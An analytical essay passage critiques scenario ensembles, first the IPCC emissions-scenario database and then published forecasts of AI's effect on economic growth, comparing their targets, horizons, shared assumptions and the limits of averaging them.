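Despite their warnings about likelihood, Guivarch and colleagues see advantages in large collections. A collection can include a wider range of assumptions and models than one team would produce. People with opposing views may also find the evidence more credible if it includes work that reflects their own. Guivarch and colleagues cite a study that compared countries' short-term pledges with a range of pathways that meet the Paris Agreement's goals. Other researchers used a collection to compare forecasts of solar power from integrated assessment models with those from other kinds of model. They were studying the practices of a research field, so they needed a broad collection of its work.

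Nappo adds that agreement among scenarios in an open collection can be evidence. The IPCC reported as a key finding that no scenario that met the 1.5°C goal had emissions peaking after 2025. Since separate teams had explored a wide range of realistic paths, including delayed action, the absence of a later peak suggests a real constraint. This argument doesn't rely on counting scenarios, so it hardly matters how many came from REMIND.

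The strength of a claim that no scenario does something depends on how independent the modelling teams were and how hard they looked for one that does. Integrated assessment models share many design choices, and teams in a large project such as ENGAGE coordinate their assumptions, so the claim is weaker than the number of scenarios implies. One valid example is enough to show that some scenario does it.

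Nappo recommends judging any collection by who controls its contents, how researchers draw conclusions from it, and whose needs it serves. The current database suits diplomats who want to know what a global target requires. It is less useful to a national government that has to plan for a divided world. Nuclear power, for instance, needs heavy investment and strong international cooperation, so it might look attractive in SSP2 but prove a costly commitment in SSP3. Because so few scenarios fall outside SSP2, statistical methods can isolate the effect of the temperature target fairly well, but not the effect of the kind of society assumed. Another study isolated both effects by using a designed set of scenarios.

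Nappo discusses two reforms. In the first, a central body would approve research questions and common rules for a series of projects, though individual teams could still submit other work. This could fill many of the gaps, but it would give the IPCC or its partners control over contested economic questions, which the IPCC gave up after 2005. In the second, researchers could see the database while it was still growing and respond to what was missing. However, teams might adjust their results to match those already there, which would make agreement between results less meaningful.

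Nappo leaves the choice open. A compromise would be to publish each submission's assumptions when it arrives but withhold its results until the deadline. Teams could then see, for example, that nobody had studied a low-growth SSP3 world, but they would not see others' results for SSP2. This would not give anyone a reason to fill such gaps.

Sognnaes and Peters object more fundamentally that the results mean little apart from the studies that produced them. When climate models all run the same scenario, the spread in their results gives some indication of uncertainty. The scenarios in the IPCC database come from studies of many different questions. One team may have asked what happens if renewable energy keeps getting cheaper, and another how to avoid overshooting a target. In the invented case, model B's date of 2060 might come from a study that assumed ten years of delay. The difference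 between 2050 and 2060 would then be the effect of that delay, not a disagreement between models, and neither median would be an estimate of anything. They therefore want the IPCC's authors to go back to the original papers and explain how results depend on assumptions.

This objection is convincing for medians, and better weighting does not resolve it. But acting on it would demand a lot from the people who write the assessments, who already have too little time to examine hundreds of scenarios one by one. The published literature is also uneven, as Sognnaes and Peters accept, but a reviewer need not give a paper more weight for containing 40 scenarios instead of two.

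Comparing a few scenarios from the same model is more manageable. The IPCC did this with two pathways to 1.5°C, one that assumes the sustainable society of SSP1 and one that relies heavily on renewable energy in SSP2. The SSP1 pathway costs considerably less. A difference between models cannot explain the gap, but the pathways differ in both society and energy strategy, so the comparison does not show how much of the saving comes from each.

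## Published forecasts of AI and economic growth treated as an ensemble

Economists' published forecasts of AI and growth also form an ensemble of opportunity. Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to growth, published between March 2023 and September 2025. Some come from public bodies, namely the OECD, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Others come from Goldman Sachs, the consultancy McKinsey, the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a university research group), Epoch AI and academic economists. The estimates range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year.

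*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, a guest article published by AI Frontiers in May 2026, compares nine forecasts, seven of them from the same list, and reports a range of 0.1% to 30%. Much of that range is real disagreement, but some of it arises because the forecasts are of different quantities.

### What each forecast measures

The table covers the 12 forecasts whose methods Cunningham summarises. He gives only a range for McKinsey (0.1–0.6 points) and Tytell (0.2–0.9). Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. A "task count" multiplies the share of work that AI can do by the saving on that work, often after allowing for how much of it firms will automate.

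| Forecast | Points a year | Target | Horizon | Structure | Compute, algorithms and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | US labour productivity | 10 years after wide adoption | Task count | Compute as background only |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | 2.8 | Productivity and output | First 10 of 20 years | One-off gain plus faster innovation | Compute as background only |
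| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 | Output of an advanced economy | Full automation within 20 years | AI takes over ever more complex tasks | One index, linked to compute, rises at a set rate |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 | US TFP | 10 years | Task count | None |
| BIS, 2024 | 2.5 | GDP | 10 years | Assumed productivity gain spreads between industries | Compute and data as background only |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.7–1.3 | Productivity | 10 years | Past technologies; task count | None |
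| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | US TFP | 10 years | Task count with links between industries | None |
| ECB, 2025 | 0.29 | Euro area TFP | 10 years | Task count | None |
| GATE, 2025 | 30 | World output | By 2035 | Model of the whole economy | Calculates compute and algorithms; no separate data |
| IMF, 2025 | 0.2 | European productivity | 5 years | Task count | None |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4–1.3 | Labour productivity in the most exposed G7 countries | 10 years | As OECD, 2024 | None |
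| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 0.15 | US productivity and GDP | To 2035 | Task count | None |

Two of the figures, Korinek and Suh's 18% and GATE's 30%, are total growth rates rather than added growth. If normal growth is 2–3%, the added growth is about 16 and 27 percentage points.

GATE reaches 30% annual growth by 2035, but AI Frontiers applies each source's growth rate to American GDP from 2026 onwards. Output would be 14 times as large after a decade of 30% growth, but only 4.5 times as large if growth rose in equal steps from 3% in the first year to 30% in the tenth. AI Frontiers also describes Korinek's 18% as 25 times Acemoglu's 0.71%, but 0.71% is Acemoglu's total for ten years, so the yearly rates differ by a factor of about 250.

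Smaller gaps have similar causes. About half of the apparent doubling in the OECD's estimate between its two papers comes from a change of definition, because the earlier paper reports TFP and the later one labour productivity. Measured as labour productivity, the earlier estimate is 0.4–0.9 points. The average annual effect also depends on the horizon. Penn Wharton expects AI to raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, which is 0.15 points a year over the first decade but 0.07 over 50 years.

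### Borrowed methods and numbers

Acemoglu's estimate is a short multiplication. AI can help with 20% of tasks, firms can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, and each automated task saves 27% of its labour cost:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × labour's share of costs ≈ 0.71%

The result implies a labour share of about 57%. The ECB and IMF papers use the same framework, and Aghion and Bunel use it for one of their two methods, with different numbers. Penn Wharton takes the 23% from the same study as Acemoglu. The IMF's three inputs are almost identical to Acemoglu's, but it assumes the gains arrive within five years, half his horizon. This doubles the yearly figure to 0.14 points and accounts for about half the gap between the two forecasts.

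The BIS took its estimate of AI's effect on productivity, 1.5 percentage points a year, from Goldman Sachs and from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, then calculated how a gain of that size would spread through the economy. Its agreement with them that AI will matter a good deal therefore adds very little evidence for that view.

### Assumptions behind the range

AI Frontiers traces the range of growth forecasts to three disagreements. The first is about which tasks AI can take over. Acemoglu separates easy tasks, where success is simple to measure, from hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough, where success depends on context. He expects AI to contribute little to the hard ones. Korinek treats difficulty as a continuous scale, with AI able to do harder tasks as compute and data grow. The second disagreement, between the OECD and Goldman Sachs, is about how much regulation, liability and habit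 will slow adoption. The third is about whether AI can automate discovery. If it can't, it makes the economy richer once, and growth then returns to normal.

Within Acemoglu's formula, the first two disagreements cannot explain the top of the range. Even if AI could do every task and firms automated all of them, the same 27% saving would raise productivity by about 15% over the decade, or roughly 1.5 points a year, which is Goldman Sachs's figure. Growth of 18% or 30% requires a different model, in which companies can build AI workers as they build machines and the extra output pays for more of them. Automated discovery isn't essential, since GATE reaches 30% with AI affecting research only through the money available for it.

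The table also has large gaps. No forecast lies between 2.8 and 18 points. Only GATE and the model by Korinek and Suh connect compute to growth, and both figures come from runs in which AI eventually does every task. The forecasts that allow for regulation or slow adoption, such as the IMF's, do not model compute, so no forecast combines rapid growth in compute and capability with slow adoption. None covers data running out, algorithms improving while chips are scarce, or investors pulling out early.

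### Why an average has no clear meaning

With each range counted at its midpoint, the 12 figures have a mean of 4.8 points a year, far from any of the forecasts, and a median of 0.9. If each group of related forecasts counts only once, the mean rises to 8.7 and the median to 1.6. The groups are Acemoglu, the ECB, the IMF and Penn Wharton; the two OECD papers; and the BIS with its two sources.

No weighting can fix this, because some of the figures are not forecasts. Korinek and Suh published three scenarios, including one in which business continues as usual, and Cunningham lists the growth rate from just one of them. He also quotes Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, who does not personally expect growth of 30% a year over the next decade. These figures describe what would happen under certain assumptions. To combine them into an expected growth rate, an analyst needs a probability for each set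 of assumptions:

expected growth = sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × expected growth in that scenario

A plain average gives the 12 sets of assumptions equal probability, a weighting nobody has defended. AI Frontiers also advises against averaging. It recommends that governments track evidence that would distinguish between the theories, such as wages by occupation, AI adoption in regulated industries, and whether research output starts to rise with spending on compute.

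### A survey with fixed scenarios

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people for both parts of that formula. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of invited experts completed it. The researchers reweighted the economists by experience and region, but that cannot correct for any unusual interest in AI among those who responded.

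Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant and can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all five-day freelance software jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can compress years of research into months or days.

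An ability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios did not specify how widely people would use AI. The slow scenario may already be close to the present, since METR's measured time horizon for software tasks had reached 12 hours by the month the survey closed, though at a success rate of only 50%.

The table gives median forecasts for the United States. The participation rate is the share of adults who work or are looking for work, now about 62%.

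| Group | Growth 2025–2029, overall forecast | Growth 2025–2029, rapid scenario | Growth 2045–2049, rapid scenario | Participation in 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

On average, the economists gave the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Their median growth forecasts for the three were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. Weighting these forecasts by the probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as their overall forecast. When explaining in writing why they expected so little extra growth, the economists most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, the combination missing from the published forecasts.

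Karger and colleagues also asked how six policies would change the results. For example, economists expected retraining support to add 0.1 points to growth and 0.5 points to participation by 2030. Estimates like these are more useful to an official choosing a policy than a forecast of growth alone.

### How much disagreement remains within a scenario

The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers and pooled the results. They then split the variance in the growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts. For this step they combined the slow and moderate scenarios.

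| Source of variance | Within scenarios | Between scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 78.7% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists | 16.1% | 0.3% |

Fixing the scenario removes only about 5% of the variance and almost none of the disagreement between economists. Assuming rapid progress even makes growth harder to predict, raising the standard deviation from 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points. Disagreement within scenarios accounts for more of the variance in some long-range forecasts, such as 40% for participation in 2050.

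This result contradicts Cunningham, who had argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and much less about the economics. But both could be right about different people. With two scenarios, the variance between them is

p × (1 − p) × D²

where p is the probability of rapid progress and D is the extra growth expected from it. With p at 14% and D at about one point, this comes to 0.12, or roughly 5% of the total variance of 2.2. For a group that expected rapid progress to add 13 points, it would be about 20, far more than all the variance in this survey. The finding therefore holds for people who expect even very capable AI to change growth modestly. Cunningham's list includes models that predict the opposite.

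Some of the disagreement within scenarios may also be about AI. Each scenario covers both office work and robotics, so two economists could accept "rapid" progress but picture different machines. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming slower progress in robotics. They also suggest that the historical figures shown in the survey may have kept forecasts close to past growth.

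### One model with three sets of inputs

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which runs three sets of assumptions about AI through one model of the American economy. The paper assigns no probabilities to the scenarios. The paper publishes its equations and inputs, and readers can change the main inputs in an online tool. The institute belongs to Anthropic, which sells AI and has an interest in how people see AI's effects, although the paper states that its views are the authors' own.

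| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects in 2030 (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people do with AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used, as a logarithm (a) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated one | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Result:** GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
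| **Result:** growth over the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| **Result:** unemployment in 2030 | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, the model has growth of 2% and unemployment of 3.8%. The gain in TFP is approximately

labour's share of income × m × d × a

For the substantial scenario, that is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. GDP rises by more because automation raises the return on capital, which attracts investment. The calculation is Acemoglu's multiplication in another form, and the modest scenario's inputs are close to his 20%, 23% and 27%. The main difference is that the gain arrives by 2030 instead of over ten years.

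Unemployment comes from a second part of the model. AI reduces the demand for people in cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of workers. Wages in those occupations fall, but too slowly to keep everyone employed, so companies lay some people off. Those workers look for jobs in other occupations, where they are less likely to be hired. From the modest scenario to the extreme one, AI gets more capable, replaces more of the people who use it, and creates fewer new tasks, while changing occupation becomes harder. Because these four things change together, the three results alone are not enough to work out how much of the unemployment comes from capability.

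In the paper's sensitivity tests of the extreme scenario, which keep the assumptions about AI the same, unemployment in 2030 is 3.1% if cognitive wages adjust immediately and 15.2% if they adjust very slowly. Immediate adjustment leaves those wages 42% below their level without AI. A forecast of AI's capability is therefore a poor guide to unemployment without an assumption about how quickly wages adjust.

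The model does not represent compute, algorithms and data as separate drivers. It has only one kind of capital, so it does not distinguish chips from office buildings. Korinek and colleagues set AI's progress by hand, so neither economic growth nor AI research improves AI in the model. AI does raise research budgets by raising GDP, but in the extreme scenario this adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the stronger feedback probably makes the effect on innovation too small. To study a chip shortage, a user would have to guess how much it reduced AI's abilities and enter that guess.

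### Comparing the two exercises

Growth in the extreme scenario averages about 6.9% a year from 2024 to 2030, roughly twice the 3.3% that economists expected from rapid progress. The scenario's 15.4% growth rate is not comparable with the economists' figure, because it covers only the final year and theirs is a five-year average.

Adoption probably explains little of the remaining difference. In the rapid scenario, economists expected people to use generative AI in 24% of working hours in 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI performs or assists with a similar share, 30% of all work. The bigger difference seems to be AI's effect on that work, because under the model's assumptions AI more than doubles productivity and usually replaces the worker.

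The two studies also show how much forecasts depend on the question asked. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast growth directly, the median answer was 2.4%. Korinek and colleagues instead had a polling company ask 10,980 American adults about AI, including which tasks it would master and how widely people would use it. They ran the answers of the 3,259 people who completed every item through the model, which gave median growth of 5.3% in the year to 2030. These results closely match the substantial scenario, in which growth averages about 3.4% a year from 2024. People's views on AI therefore imply roughly a percentage point more growth than people forecast directly, although the surveys were at least six months apart and questioned different people.

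### What a database of AI trajectories would need

Cunningham's list has one growth figure or range for each forecast, with notes on compute and employment and written summaries of most of the methods, whereas the IPCC's database stores whole paths. The online tools for GATE and the Anthropic Institute's model also produce whole paths, but each tool covers a single model, and one reports world output while the other reports American GDP.

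The problems in the growth table suggest the minimum fields a shared database would need. The example below fills in those fields for two entries.

| Field | Acemoglu | Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Upper estimate | Scenario without a probability |
| Measure and place | TFP, United States | GDP, United States |
| Growth without AI | Not needed for the TFP gain | 2% a year |
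| Period | Total over 10 years | Monthly path to 2030 |
| Capability and use | 20% of tasks, 23% of those automated | 50% of tasks, AI used for 60% of that work |
| Physical compute | Absent | Not separate from other capital |
| Algorithms and data | Absent | Included in capability set by hand |
| Feedback from growth to AI | None | None |
| Source of method and numbers | Published studies of exposure and costs | Task-based models; surveys; data on the use of Claude |
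| Uncertainty | Below 0.53% if hard tasks yield less | Reruns with other wage and capital settings |

The database should also store a value for every year, a version date for each entry and, for simulation models, the runs that found no solution.

The 12 growth forecasts would still not be a good source on compute with these fields filled in. An analyst searching for scenarios with slow growth in compute would find that field empty for ten of them. The other two are single runs of models whose compute assumptions a user can change, so the quickest way to get such scenarios would be to rerun those models with fewer chips.
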